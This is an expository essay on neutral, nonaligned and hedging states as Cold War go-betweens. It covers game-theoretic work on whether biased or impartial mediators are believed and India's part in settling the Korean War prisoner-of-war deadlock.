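# Neutral and Nonaligned States as Mediators, and What Is Lost When They Join Blocs

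## Neutral, nonaligned and hedging states, and the work they do between rivals

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991, the American-led NATO alliance faced the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Many states belonged to neither, and some of them did work that the two sides found hard to do themselves. They gave rival delegations a place to meet, passed messages between hostile governments, drafted compromise texts, held prisoners and recorded nuclear tests. Europe now has fewer such states. Sweden joined NATO on 7 March 2024, after staying out of alliances for some two centuries (Zander 2025). Governments elsewhere face a similar choice over the American and Chinese coalitions on artificial intelligence of 2025 and 2026. Historians and diplomats disagree about whether anything useful is lost when a state joins a bloc, partly because people often use "neutral", "nonaligned" and "hedging" as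 if they meant the same thing.

### Neutrality in law and as policy

Neutrality in its legal sense concerns war. The word comes from the Latin for "neither of two", and *Neutrality and Nonalignment in World Politics during the Cold War* (Fischer, Aunesluoma and Makko, 2016) gives its basic meaning as staying out of a war between other states. The rules date from a peace conference at The Hague, which produced the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907; text from the International Committee of the Red Cross). Under the convention, armies may not move troops or supplies across neutral territory, and the neutral state must not let them. It may resist such movements by force without becoming a party to the war. It need not stop arms sales to the warring states, but any restriction it imposes must apply equally to both sides.

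The same convention requires a neutral state to intern soldiers of a warring army who take refuge on its soil, as far from the fighting as it can. It must feed and clothe them until peace is made, when it can recover the cost. It must also guard certain wounded soldiers so that they do not return to the fight. Neutral states therefore had a legal role, long before the Cold War, in holding one side's soldiers under a guard that the other side had reason to accept.

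These duties begin only when a war does. A state can declare itself neutral for a single war, or it can promise to stay neutral in all future ones, which lawyers call permanent neutrality. Switzerland made that promise in an agreement with the great powers in 1815. Austria made it in October 1955, just after the last troops of the four powers that had occupied it since the Second World War left. An Austrian delegation had already signed a memorandum in Moscow that committed the country to neutrality on the Swiss model, according to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*. Parliament then adopted the *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), in which, in International Constitutional Law's text, Austria declares its permanent neutrality "of her own free will" and promises never to join a military alliance or allow foreign bases on its territory. There is reason to doubt that the choice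 was entirely free. The International Institute for Peace's *Friends with Enemies* (2020), the organisers' conclusions from a Vienna conference in honour of Austrian neutrality, describes neutrality as what Austria in effect had to accept to regain its sovereignty.

Sweden and Finland had no such law. Their neutrality was a policy that a government could in principle drop at any time, so reputation mattered more. Fischer and colleagues explain that a permanently neutral state has to avoid anything in peacetime that would make its neutrality in a future war hard to practise or believe, and so it refuses alliances and foreign bases. It does not have to be neutral about ideas. All four of the classic European neutrals (Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland) were market democracies with Western sympathies. Washington gave them little credit for this at first, and Secretary of State John Foster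 Dulles called neutrality "immoral". Janssens, in a history thesis at the University of Virginia, traces how American officials slowly came to accept the Swedish and Swiss versions.

### Nonalignment and hedging

Nonalignment is younger than neutrality and has no basis in law. It developed in the 1950s among states that had recently left colonial rule, India first among them. A nonaligned state refuses to join either bloc, where a bloc is a group of states tied to one leading power by alliance, supply or membership rules. It keeps the right to take sides on particular issues, and nonaligned states have gone to war when they thought it served their interests.

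The Non-Aligned Movement has its origin partly in a failed attempt at go-between work. In the autumn of 1960 the leaders of Ghana, India, Indonesia, Yugoslavia and the United Arab Republic (Egypt, then in union with Syria) were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, and they tried to bring President Eisenhower and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, into talks. They did not succeed, but they stayed in touch. Homer Jack, in *Belgrade*, tells the story as the only American with official observer status at the conference that followed. Presidents Nasser of Egypt and Tito of Yugoslavia wrote to 21 governments in April 1961, and in June a preparatory meeting in Cairo argued over whom to invite. Some delegates worried about countries that were nonaligned in name only. The meeting settled on five criteria:

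- The state follows an independent policy based on coexistence and nonalignment, or is moving towards one.
- It consistently supports movements for national independence.
- It belongs to no multilateral military alliance that its members concluded in the context of great-power conflicts.
- If it has a bilateral military agreement with a great power, or belongs to a regional defence pact, the parties did not deliberately conclude it in that context.
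- If it has granted bases to a foreign power, it did not do so in that context either.

The last two criteria are loose. A state could have a military treaty with Moscow or Washington, and even a foreign base, if the arrangement had some other purpose, which the state itself would usually explain.

Twenty-five states took part in the Belgrade conference in September 1961. Nigeria, Togo and Upper Volta had publicly declined. The founders had different aims for it. Ancic (2017), in *Belgrade, The 1961 Non-Aligned Conference*, describes the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, pressing for a meeting about war and peace between the blocs, while others cared more about colonialism. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on the opening day, and the conference did not condemn it. Jack, who was on the whole a friend of the nonaligned, wrote of "a curious and dismaying double standard". The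 leaders sent letters to President Kennedy and Khrushchev, and visits followed, but Ancic finds that the conference had little leverage over the two blocs beyond moral appeal.

Hedging differs from neutrality and nonalignment because it concerns dependence. A hedging state keeps useful ties with both rivals so that neither can put too much pressure on it. It doesn't have to declare a position or join a movement. Yugoslavia hedged after its break with Moscow. Ancic reports that the political scientist Alvin Rubinstein saw Tito's nonalignment as partly a way to gain bargaining power with both blocs and partly a way to open markets in the Third World. A government can therefore call itself nonaligned while hedging through trade, and it can remain nonaligned after those ties no longer protect it much from pressure.

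### Finland, Sweden and India at the edges

Finland signed a Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance with the Soviet Union on 6 April 1948. Soviet negotiators first proposed their new treaty with Hungary as the model, but the Finns refused it. According to Kansikas (2017), in *Dismantling the Soviet Security System*, the two sides instead agreed that Finland would fight off an attack by Germany or its allies, with Soviet help only if both governments consented, and would join no alliance directed against the Soviet Union. The preamble recorded Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts. Keijo Korhonen (1973), in *Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance*, called the treaty fully compatible with neutrality. Although he was a senior official in the Finnish foreign ministry, the text gives his claim fair support, because the Soviet Union's treaties with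 its allies required aid against any aggressor anywhere, and Finland's did not.

But in practice, the treaty also constrained Finland's trade. In August 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, invoked it when he asked President Urho Kekkonen to postpone a free-trade agreement with the European Community. Finland waited until the following summer to sign. The treaty's military clauses concerned a German invasion, so Moscow was plainly applying the treaty more broadly. Kansikas places Cold War Finland in a "grey zone".

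Without a treaty, Sweden quietly prepared for Western help in case the Soviet Union attacked. *Had There Been a War* (1994), the report of the official Commission on Neutrality Policy, examines the archives for 1949 to 1969. The armed forces had earmarked about thirty officers for wartime liaison duty, some to strengthen the attachés' offices at Swedish missions abroad and others to receive foreign officers at Sweden's wartime headquarters. They had a secure telex link to the US Air Force in West Germany, and they had lengthened a few runways near the east coast beyond what Swedish aircraft needed, most plausibly so that damaged Western bombers could land there. The commission found no Western guarantee or joint war plans, and it judged the preparations lawful because they did not commit Sweden to anything. It also found that Prime Minister Tage Erlander had deliberately misled parliament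 in 1959, when he ruled out any such preparations or consultations with members of an alliance.

The commission's inquiry did not study intelligence in depth, and reported that the Defence Staff seemed to have no formal agreement with foreign partners on peacetime exchange. But documents later leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a secret 1954 intelligence treaty with the United States and other countries, according to History News Network's *Cold War treaty confirms Sweden was not neutral*. The Swedish intelligence scholar Wilhelm Agrell called it an alliance relationship in peacetime. Scholars still dispute whether Sweden could have stayed out of a war. Dalsjö (2013), in *The hidden rationality of Sweden's policy of neutrality during the Cold War*, contrasts the usual view that the policy aimed to keep Sweden out of war with a dissenting view that it mainly served peacetime and domestic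 purposes. The commission thought Moscow very likely suspected the cooperation anyway.

India signed its treaty with Moscow on 9 August 1971, months before its war with Pakistan. In Article IV of the *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Cooperation* (1971), in "The World and Japan" Database, the Soviet Union affirms its respect for Indian nonalignment. Article VIII rules out alliances directed against the other party. Article IX requires each party to refuse assistance to anyone fighting the other, and if either is attacked or threatened with attack, the two must consult at once to remove the threat. Article X forbids any obligation to other states, secret or public, that conflicts with the treaty. The duty to consult applies more widely than in Finland's treaty, which covered only Germany and its allies, but it does not commit either party to fight.

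The Parliament of India's *Treaty of Peace, Friendship and Co-operation* (1971) records the government telling parliament that nonalignment was "a dynamic policy" able to adapt to changing situations. Minoo Masani replied in *Is India a Soviet Ally* that Articles IX and X created the obligations of a defensive military alliance, and that India's need for Soviet arms and aid made it an unequal one. India could still meet the Belgrade criteria by saying that the treaty was about Pakistan. The more telling evidence came after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. India told Moscow privately that it was unhappy, but, as an article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune recounts, its Soviet ties kept it from criticising the invasion in public and hindered its efforts to improve relations with Washington in the 1980s.

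Formal status is a poor guide to how far a state leans. Sweden had the clearest formal neutrality of the three, yet it misled its own parliament about its military contacts. Absorption, the move of a neutral, nonaligned or hedging state into one bloc by choice or under pressure, can likewise be well advanced before the state signs a treaty. When Sweden formally joined NATO in 2024, some of the working ties were already seventy years old.

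### Five tasks, and how to judge them

The work that such states do between rivals falls into five tasks, and they ask for quite different things.

| Task | What the third state does | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting | Gives the rivals a place to meet | Acceptance by both sides |
| Carrying messages | Passes proposals or warnings between governments | Acceptance by both sides, and access to the people who decide |
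| Drafting compromises | Writes terms that both sides might sign | A seat in the room |
| Custody | Holds people or things that both sides care about | Trained staff, often in large numbers |
| Testing | Produces technical evidence that both sides can use | Equipment, and specialists to run it |

Diplomats use the term "good offices" for hosting talks and carrying messages, which let two parties talk without the third state proposing what they should agree to. Drafting is part of mediation, which includes offering advice, information or terms. Testing matters most for verification, which means checking whether the parties keep an agreement. A small state with a suitable venue and a discreet foreign ministry can provide good offices. For custody and testing, a state also needs money, staff and instruments, however impartial it is.

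Judging whether a third state mattered requires asking what it did, whether the outcome depended on it, and who else could have done it. The New York attempt of 1960 fails the second test because the five leaders acted but no talks followed. Many claims that pass the second test are weaker on the third, since a host can contribute a good deal and still be easy to replace. The International Institute for Peace credits the European neutrals with particular success in mediation and arms control, but concedes that Norway and Germany, both NATO members, took on many of the same roles.

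The concession is unusual because most accounts of neutral diplomacy come from the neutral states' own diplomats, institutes and official historians, who have reasons to be generous. Neutrality only works if others believe in it, so promoting its usefulness is part of a foreign ministry's job. Fischer and colleagues argue that neutrality also stayed politically potent at home long after it had outlived its original purpose. Zander notes that Swedes came to credit their peace to conscious choices, where a historian might see two centuries of uncertain balancing. Erlander's answer of 1959 is the extreme case. The rivals' own records are usually better evidence, because they can show whether American or Soviet officials asked for the neutral's help, used what it gave them, or had another channel open at the time.

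### Two rival views

On one view, go-betweens are a shared resource that every state needs and that blocs destroy. The International Institute for Peace makes this case by describing neutral states as barriers between blocs, bridges for dialogue and sources of new ideas. It stresses that the European neutrals had to build up their reputation and skills. A state that joins an alliance gives up some of that standing and cannot regain it by leaving.

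The opposing view is that rivals settle serious matters directly and find a go-between when they want one. Fischer and colleagues lend this view some support, although they are sympathetic to their subject. In their account, neutral policy stayed within limits set by the superpower-led blocs. If the superpowers set those limits, then neutral help was available mostly when they had a use for it, and in such cases a superpower can generally find a friendly government, a UN official or a tactful ally to help instead.

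Much of the disagreement over what is lost when a neutral state joins a bloc is about how long it takes to replace what that state provided. A new venue might take a week to arrange, but a laboratory whose readings both sides have learned to trust might take ten years to replace. Losing the neutral state could do harm in the second case, provided that the rivals were using the laboratory's readings.

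## Whether a go-between without a stake is believed

A go-between who tells one rival what the other will fight for is useful only if the listener believes it, whereas a state that hosts talks can be useful even if neither rival does. Neutral states have usually argued that they can be trusted because they have no stake in the dispute. Since the early 2000s, political scientists have used game theory to examine whether that is a good reason, and some have concluded that rivals should ignore a mediator who wants only peace.

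### Why rivals fight when both would lose

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. One standard explanation of why they fight anyway, set out by the political scientist James Fearon in 1995, is private information. Each government knows better than its rival how much it would endure to get its way, and each has a reason to exaggerate it.

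Suppose A and B have to divide 100. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B is either flexible or resolute, and only B knows which. War would leave A with 20, a flexible B with 30 and a resolute B with 50.

| | If B is flexible | If B is resolute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A demands 60 | B accepts, A gets 60 | B fights, A gets 20 |
| A demands 40 | B accepts, A gets 40 | B accepts, A gets 40 |

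If A knew that B was resolute, it would demand 40, and both sides would do better than in a war. But A thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that B is resolute. Demanding 60 gives A an average of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48, compared with a certain 40 from the lower demand. A therefore demands 60 and runs a 30 percent risk of a war that neither side wants.

B cannot solve this by talking. A resolute B would say that it was resolute, but so would a flexible B, because it gets 60 instead of 40 if A believes the claim, so A learns nothing from hearing it. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. Making them doesn't lower the speaker's payoff, and they affect the outcome only by changing what the listener believes. A government can send a costly signal instead, for example by mobilising its army, but that makes war more likely.

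A mediator could help if it knew more about B than A did. Suppose the mediator knows for certain whether B is flexible or resolute, and A believes the mediator. A then demands 60 from a flexible B and 40 from a resolute one. A expects to get 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54, and there is no war. A resolute B gains too, because it gets 60 rather than the 50 it would get from a war.

### Why a wish for peace is not enough

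Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On* (2003) asks when A should believe such a mediator. A mediator that cares only about avoiding war will say B is resolute whatever it thinks, because A will then lower its demand to 40, which either kind of B will accept. If it says B is flexible, A will demand 60, which is safe only if the mediator is right. A can work out that the mediator would say "resolute" in either case, so it ignores the advice and demands 60 as before.

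The argument holds only if the mediator can be wrong. A mediator that was never wrong could honestly call B flexible without risking war, because B would then accept the higher demand. But even a tiny chance of error makes "resolute" the safer answer, and real mediators are never close to certain about another government's resolve.

A mediator that also cares how much A gets has a reason to tell the truth. Let b be the weight it puts on A's share, and c its own loss if war comes. Suppose it believes that B is flexible but is wrong with probability q. If it says "resolute" anyway, A gets 40, which the mediator values at 40b. If it reports honestly, A demands 60 and gets 60 − 40q on average, while the mediator bears an expected loss of qc from war. Honesty is the better choice when

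b(20 − 40q) > qc

With q = 0.1 and c = 20, the left side is 16b and the right side is 2, so b must exceed 0.125. The mediator has to care about A's share more than an eighth as much as A does. If the mediator only wants peace, b is zero and the condition fails at any positive q. A mediator more averse to war needs a larger b. If c rises to 100, b must exceed 0.625.

Even a mediator that makes mistakes can greatly reduce the risk of war once A believes it. If it is equally likely to misread either kind of B, q = 0.1 means that it misreads about one B in five. The risk of war then falls from 30 percent to about 6 percent, and A's expected share rises from 48 to just under 50.

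Kydd's own model is richer than this. B's losses from fighting can lie anywhere in a range, A can make any offer, and the mediator receives a signal about B that is right more often than wrong. The incentive is the same, since telling A that B is ready to fight either makes war less likely or leaves the risk unchanged. Kydd also finds an upper limit on useful bias. A mediator that was "more royalist than the king" would want A to stand firm even where A, with the same information, would give way, so it would withhold the warning that B is ready to fight. The simple example has no upper limit because its mediator counts A's losses from war as A does.

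Two cases illustrate the argument. In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In June 1999, while NATO was bombing Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to see Slobodan Milosevic. The Russians told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe bad news from Moscow because Russia was on Serbia's side.

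Two cases are limited evidence, and the second is disputed. Kydd cites a counterargument that Russia had stopped backing Milosevic by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

If Kydd is right, though, an ally is often the best messenger for bad news. A state that joins a bloc may become more credible when it urges its new partners to give way, but it might also know less about the other side. Kydd suggests that good mediators are rare because they need to favour the side they are addressing and also know its opponent well, and the people who know the opponent best have often come to share its views. Haig could judge what the British would do because he had worked with British officials for years, but that history made him useless to the Argentines. Hedging states, which have working ties to both rivals, may be more likely than loyal allies to have both qualities.

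### Different meanings of "neutral"

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that impartial mediators generally outperform biased ones. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as impartial. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care which settlement the parties reach, while Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers a settlement somewhere between the two on offer.

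Suppose the mediator in the example thinks A should get 55. Rauchhaus would call it neutral, because 55 lies between 40 and 60. But 60 is closer than 40 to the mediator's ideal, so it would like A to demand 60 when that is safe, which gives it the kind of motive for honesty that Kydd requires. If its ideal were exactly 50, it would have no preference between the two deals and would again want only peace.

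Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, compared these definitions himself and added a third model, by Alastair Smith and Allan Stam. He found that under all three, nobody should believe a mediator that wants to prevent war but has no view on the terms. This is the theory's most robust result, since it does not depend on how one defines bias, but it applies to fewer real states than one might think. The European neutrals had Western sympathies and India was ready to take sides, and a listener could take these preferences into account unless the government concerned insisted that it had none.

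### Vouching for the other side

*The Honest Broker*, which became a journal article in 2006, considers two sides that both like a deal but fear that the other will cheat. For example, the deal might be worth 1 to each side if both keep it and 0 if both break it. If only one side keeps it, that side loses 1 and the cheat gains 0.5. Each side would rather keep the deal if it were sure the other would, but it will do so only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to keep it. A mediator can help by vouching for each side to the other.

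Bias does harm here because a mediator that favours A will vouch for A even if it expects A to cheat, so B should not listen. A mediator that only wants cooperation will vouch for everybody, so neither side should believe it. In a one-time interaction, the only mediator both sides can believe is one that would rather see no deal than see either side cheated, a preference Kydd calls exploitation aversion. He traces it to a preference for moderate terms combined with a limited fear of war, because a mediator that feared war enough would say anything to prevent it.

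A mediator that can credibly warn one side may therefore be unable to reassure the other. Russia could credibly tell Serbia that NATO would invade, but on this account it could not have credibly assured NATO that Serbia would keep its promises.

Kydd then considers a mediator that works repeatedly but is never hired again after vouching for a side that goes on to cheat. The prospect of future work can keep this mediator honest even if it is somewhat biased or wants only cooperation. Kydd thinks the United Nations could have such an incentive, as could countries that specialise in conflict resolution, such as the Scandinavian states. He contrasts them with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain a great deal from an Israeli–Palestinian agreement and had little reason to think about his next mediation. Jacob Bercovitch and Allison Houston surveyed 364 mediation efforts after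 1945 and found that mediators with a continuing relationship to the parties tended to succeed more often, which loosely fits Kydd's idea.

The best defense of neutral states' credibility is that they have reputations to protect, but this deters false assurances better than false warnings. If a mediator vouches for a state that then cheats, the cheating shows that the mediator was wrong. In the example with A and B, if a mediator falsely says that B is "resolute", A demands 40, B accepts, and nobody finds out. If an honest mediator mistakenly says "flexible", a war follows and the mediator has to explain its mistake. A could catch a habitual liar only by noticing, over many disputes, that it said "resolute" far more than 30 percent of the time, and crises between nuclear powers are too rare to reveal that pattern.

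### What the mediator knows

So far the mediator has had information about B that A lacks. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, asked how the mediator would get this information. If it learns about B by asking B, B has the same reason to bluff as before. If A believes the mediator, a flexible B will tell the mediator that it is resolute, because that is worth 60 to it instead of 40. If A does not believe the mediator, B can safely tell it the truth, but the mediator can do nothing with what it learns.

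They prove this for a wide class of crises. The theorem mainly requires that either side can always choose war over terms it dislikes, and that the uncertainty concerns something private, such as each side's own cost of fighting. Under these conditions, a mediator that knows only what the parties tell it can bring about only outcomes they could have reached by talking directly. This holds whatever the mediator's preferences, however many times it shuttles between capitals, and whether or not it keeps the messages secret.

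The proof shows how the two sides could reach any outcome a mediator could produce without using one. They announce their true positions, along with random numbers that replace any chance element in the mediator's advice. If either government departs from this script, both choose war, even where a settlement would suit them, which is hard to picture in practice. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that related work finds different results when the uncertainty is about who would win.

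Where its conditions hold, the theorem is a serious problem for the usual picture of shuttle diplomacy, but it leaves room for mediators with their own sources of information. Fey and Ramsay give the example of Robert Gates, an American official who went to India and Pakistan in 1990 and shared US intelligence and the results of war games to persuade both governments that neither would gain from a war. Few neutral states had comparable information to offer a superpower. But neutral states did have embassies in both camps, and a good ambassador learns things that nobody has told him officially. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that experienced diplomats who know a country and its combatants well are more effective mediators. Such knowledge is probably more useful in a civil war than in judging the resolve of the Soviet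 Politburo.

### What the statistical studies find

Burcu Savun tested the importance of information in a 2008 study, which Fey and Ramsay summarise. To measure what a potential mediator could find out for itself, she used its diplomatic missions in the disputing countries and its trade and alliances with them. She then used these measures to estimate both whether mediation took place and whether it succeeded.

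| Mediator's independent information | Predicted chance that mediation occurs | Predicted chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Low | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Medium | 23.1% | 18.2% |
| High | 55.9% | 39.7% |

The differences are very large. But embassies, trade and alliances also give a state a stake in the result and ways to apply pressure, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from knowledge.

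Fey and Ramsay's own test uses a dataset that divides 688 disputes from 1937 to 1984 into phases, and it measures whether a dispute ended in a given phase. Earlier work had counted many activities as mediation, but Fey and Ramsay separated go-betweens who acted before any third party had done fact-finding from third parties who arbitrated or got negotiations started. The odds that a dispute would end were roughly double when a third party arbitrated or started negotiations. They were about one and a half times as high with go-betweens, but that difference was not statistically significant.

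This result, which Fey and Ramsay take as support for their theorem, is only weak evidence for it. The estimate for go-betweens is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect or with an effect as large as arbitration's. Rauchhaus, who drew on the same collection, found that mediation aimed at missing information was highly effective, more so than coercion.

In the same analysis, third parties who only helped the rivals talk to each other, as a neutral host does when it provides a meeting place, were associated with nearly triple the odds of the rivalry ending. Rivals who agree to meet may already be close to settling, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the venue.

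Fey and Ramsay also cite a laboratory experiment in which 212 students at the University of Maryland simulated a border crisis between Ecuador and Peru. Mediators who could change the payoffs through simulated aid or sanctions led the players to better results and shorter crises, but those who could only pass messages did not. This fits the theorem, except that students with message-passing mediators reached agreement more often than those with no mediator.

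As evidence on bias, Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of mediation in crises between 1918 and 1988. States that had challenged the status quo did worse when the mediator was their ally, as one would expect if they had taken that ally's advice to give way. Kydd concedes that many of these mediators were great powers that may have used rewards and threats on their allies, so advice alone may not explain the result.

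Most of the other evidence comes from civil wars. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, reviews it and adds a study of mediation attempts between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which had more than one mediator. She found that an agreement was more likely if the team included a friend of each side, as long as the team was small. The results were less clear on whether the agreement then stopped the violence. *Leanings and Dealings*, which covers civil-war mediation by international organisations from 1975 to 2004, has a similar result. Organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out of the conflict.

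Svensson (2007), in *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, distinguished mediators who favoured the government from those who favoured the rebels. According to Menninga, he found that pro-government mediators made a signed agreement more likely and pro-rebel mediators had no effect. Svensson studies whether the parties can commit to a deal, and earlier research had suggested that a biased third party can act as guarantor for the side that is losing strength. A guarantor does more than talk, so the finding neither confirms nor refutes Kydd's models.

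None of these studies could assign mediators to conflicts at random. Menninga notes that disputants turn to mediators in the hardest cases, which they have failed to settle alone, and this makes mediation look less useful than it is. States with historical links to the parties are also more likely to offer help, and a state might prefer to offer it where success looks near, which would make that state look more effective than it is. Savun models whether mediation occurs alongside whether it succeeds, which corrects for some of this, but only for the influences she could measure.

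Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the potential mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to come forward. If so, less effective mediators would be overrepresented in the record. His argument depends on the claim that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. He supports that claim with qualitative evidence, so his argument is better treated as a warning about the statistics than as another statistical result.

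The parties also have a say in who mediates. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, argues that they will accept a biased mediator when uncertainty is high and the bias is not too great, and that such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. If that is right, a comparison of mediators who served could show no effect of bias, even though bias had determined which mediators the parties accepted.

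The studies provide reasonable evidence that knowledgeable mediators do better. They are much less informative about neutrality, partly because each defines it differently and partly because civil wars are a poor proxy for a contest between two superpowers.

### Work that needs less belief

Kydd notes that he models only one of the things mediators do. His mediator makes a claim about another government's resolve that the listener cannot check. A state that hosts talks or guards prisoners makes no such claim, and both sides can count the prisoners and send someone to inspect the camp. Impartiality may still matter a good deal for such work, but for a different reason. Both sides have to let the third state in, so both must believe that it will not use its position against them.

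Fey and Ramsay's theorem also compares mediated talks with direct ones, so it has little bearing on rivals who cannot talk directly. Fey and Ramsay mention the United States and Iran, which have no embassies in each other's capitals, and the Oslo talks, where Norway helped an Israeli government negotiate secretly with the Palestinians when open talks would have met strong opposition in Israel. In such cases a go-between with no information of its own and no stake in the outcome can still be useful, as long as it delivers messages accurately.

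Kydd's argument applies partly to carrying messages and drafting compromises. A messenger who delivers a text word for word makes no claim of their own, but one who adds that the sender means it is asking to be believed. Both sides can read a draft treaty for themselves, but if the drafter privately assures one side that the other will sign, that side has to decide whether to believe it.

Technical evidence can require the least trust in the go-between. If a neutral laboratory publishes its seismic recordings of a suspected nuclear test, American and Soviet scientists can compare them with their own, so it matters much less what the laboratory's government hopes they will find. The government's motives matter again if outsiders cannot examine the instruments or the laboratory releases only some of the recordings.

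## India and the nonaligned states in the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis

India's first important message in the Korean War was an accurate warning that the Americans ignored. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950, and by the autumn an American-led force under the United Nations flag, the UN Command, had driven the invaders back. In the early hours of 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, summoned the Indian ambassador in Beijing, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed into the North. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, so the warning went through Delhi. President Truman thought Panikkar too friendly to the Chinese Communists and suspected a bluff. American troops crossed anyway, and within weeks they were fighting a large Chinese army. Haig's warning to Galtieri met much the same disbelief.

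In 1952 India drafted a compromise on prisoners of war, and it later sent troops to guard them. Both tasks depended less on other governments believing what India told them.

### Why the prisoners held up the armistice

Armistice talks began in July 1951. By early 1952 the two sides had agreed on everything except what to do with their prisoners. According to Barnes's *Ending the Korean War*, about 47,000 of the Chinese and North Koreans in UN Command camps said they would violently resist going home. Truman told his negotiators that the men must have a choice. The Chinese and North Koreans replied that the 1949 Geneva Convention required each side to return all its prisoners, as its text does.

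Neither government could easily give way. Beijing would be embarrassed if thousands of Chinese soldiers chose Taiwan, where the defeated Nationalists now ruled, and Truman would not force prisoners to return. The deadlock lasted more than six months, while the fighting continued, until the UN Command broke off the talks in the autumn of 1952.

### Menon's resolution

The dispute then moved to the UN General Assembly. The United States and twenty other countries sponsored a draft resolution that endorsed the American position. V. K. Krishna Menon, Nehru's spokesman on Korea, expected China to reject it and proposed a way to stop the fighting before deciding where to send the prisoners who refused to return home.

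Under the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 610 (VII)* (1952), both sides would hand their prisoners to a commission of four states: Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Prisoners who wanted to go home would leave at once. The other prisoners' governments could send representatives to talk to them, but nobody could use force to return a prisoner or to keep him. After ninety days a political conference would take up the remaining cases, and thirty days later the United Nations would become responsible for anyone still waiting. If the four members could not reach a majority, an umpire would decide.

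The resolution affirmed the Geneva Convention in one paragraph and ruled out force in the next, so each side could find its own principle in the text. The French delegate praised it for reconciling the two principles. It is doubtful that it did, because a prisoner who refused to go home could be returned only by force.

Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, opposed the plan for most of November. Some objections were practical. In a telegram by Acheson (1952), his colleague Ernest Gross complained that a deadlock over appointing an umpire would obscure a clear moral issue with a minor procedural one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the plan to ban forced return explicitly and give the umpire a seat on the commission, according to the State Department's *Draft Memorandum of Conversation of a Meeting Held in New York* (1952).

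Acheson also disliked losing control of his allies. Britain and Canada were encouraging Menon, and a telegram to the State Department (1952) records his warning that they were "running very great risks". He asked how they would like to see the United States and the Soviet Union voting together against them. Barnes attributes the allies' unusual stubbornness to Eisenhower's victory in the American election of 4 November, because they wanted a settlement on the table before he took office and perhaps widened the war.

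The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, attacked Menon's draft on 24 November. He wanted an immediate ceasefire, with the prisoners left to a commission that included the warring parties. He also objected that the final decision would go to an umpire and then to the United Nations, which was fighting on one side of the war. His attack ended the quarrel, since Acheson could now support the draft, believing that the Communist side would never accept it. On 3 December the UN General Assembly (1952) adopted it by 54 votes to 5, with Nationalist China abstaining. China and North Korea, like the Soviet Union, rejected the resolution.

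Other countries could also have written the plan. Mexico and Peru had submitted their own drafts, and Peru's would have sent prisoners unwilling to go home to a neutral country. British diplomats helped Menon a good deal with the wording. A Canadian official, Chester Ronning, later ranked Canada's part with its success in the Suez crisis, although *Blessed Are the Peacemakers* calls that claim exaggerated. India had regular access to Beijing, which the others mostly lacked, and Beijing had indicated to Delhi that a plan of this kind might be acceptable. Beijing then rejected it, so the access was less useful than Menon had supposed.

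### How the idea came back in 1953

Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and his successors wanted to end the war. At the end of the month Zhou proposed sending prisoners who refused to go home to a neutral country for six months, during which officials from home could try to persuade them to return. China had not previously accepted that such prisoners existed. When full talks resumed in April, the Chinese and North Koreans suggested that a commission of Menon's four states and India hold the prisoners for four months, and that a political conference then settle whatever remained unresolved.

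The new American administration instead proposed freeing at once all the Korean prisoners who refused to go home, and holding the Chinese who refused for only sixty days. This infuriated Britain. Within weeks the United States offered terms that almost matched the Indian resolution, and the two sides signed them on 8 June. The terms made two useful changes to Menon's plan. India became a full member of the commission and its chair, so the commission would not have to find an umpire. Any prisoner whose future the conference had not settled would become a civilian after 120 days instead of passing to the United Nations.

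The South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, nearly wrecked the agreement by releasing 27,000 Korean prisoners. The Communist side still signed the armistice on 27 July.

Eisenhower's officials later said that nuclear threats had ended the war. Barnes doubts it because the threats came in May, after the main Chinese concessions, and were at most implicit. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made one of them in Delhi, hinting to Nehru that the war might escalate and assuming that Nehru would tell Beijing. India denied passing it on. Ordinary military pressure is harder to dismiss as a cause. Barnes thinks American attacks on irrigation dams in the North had little military effect, but North Korea badly wanted to rebuild and China was tired of the expense of the war.

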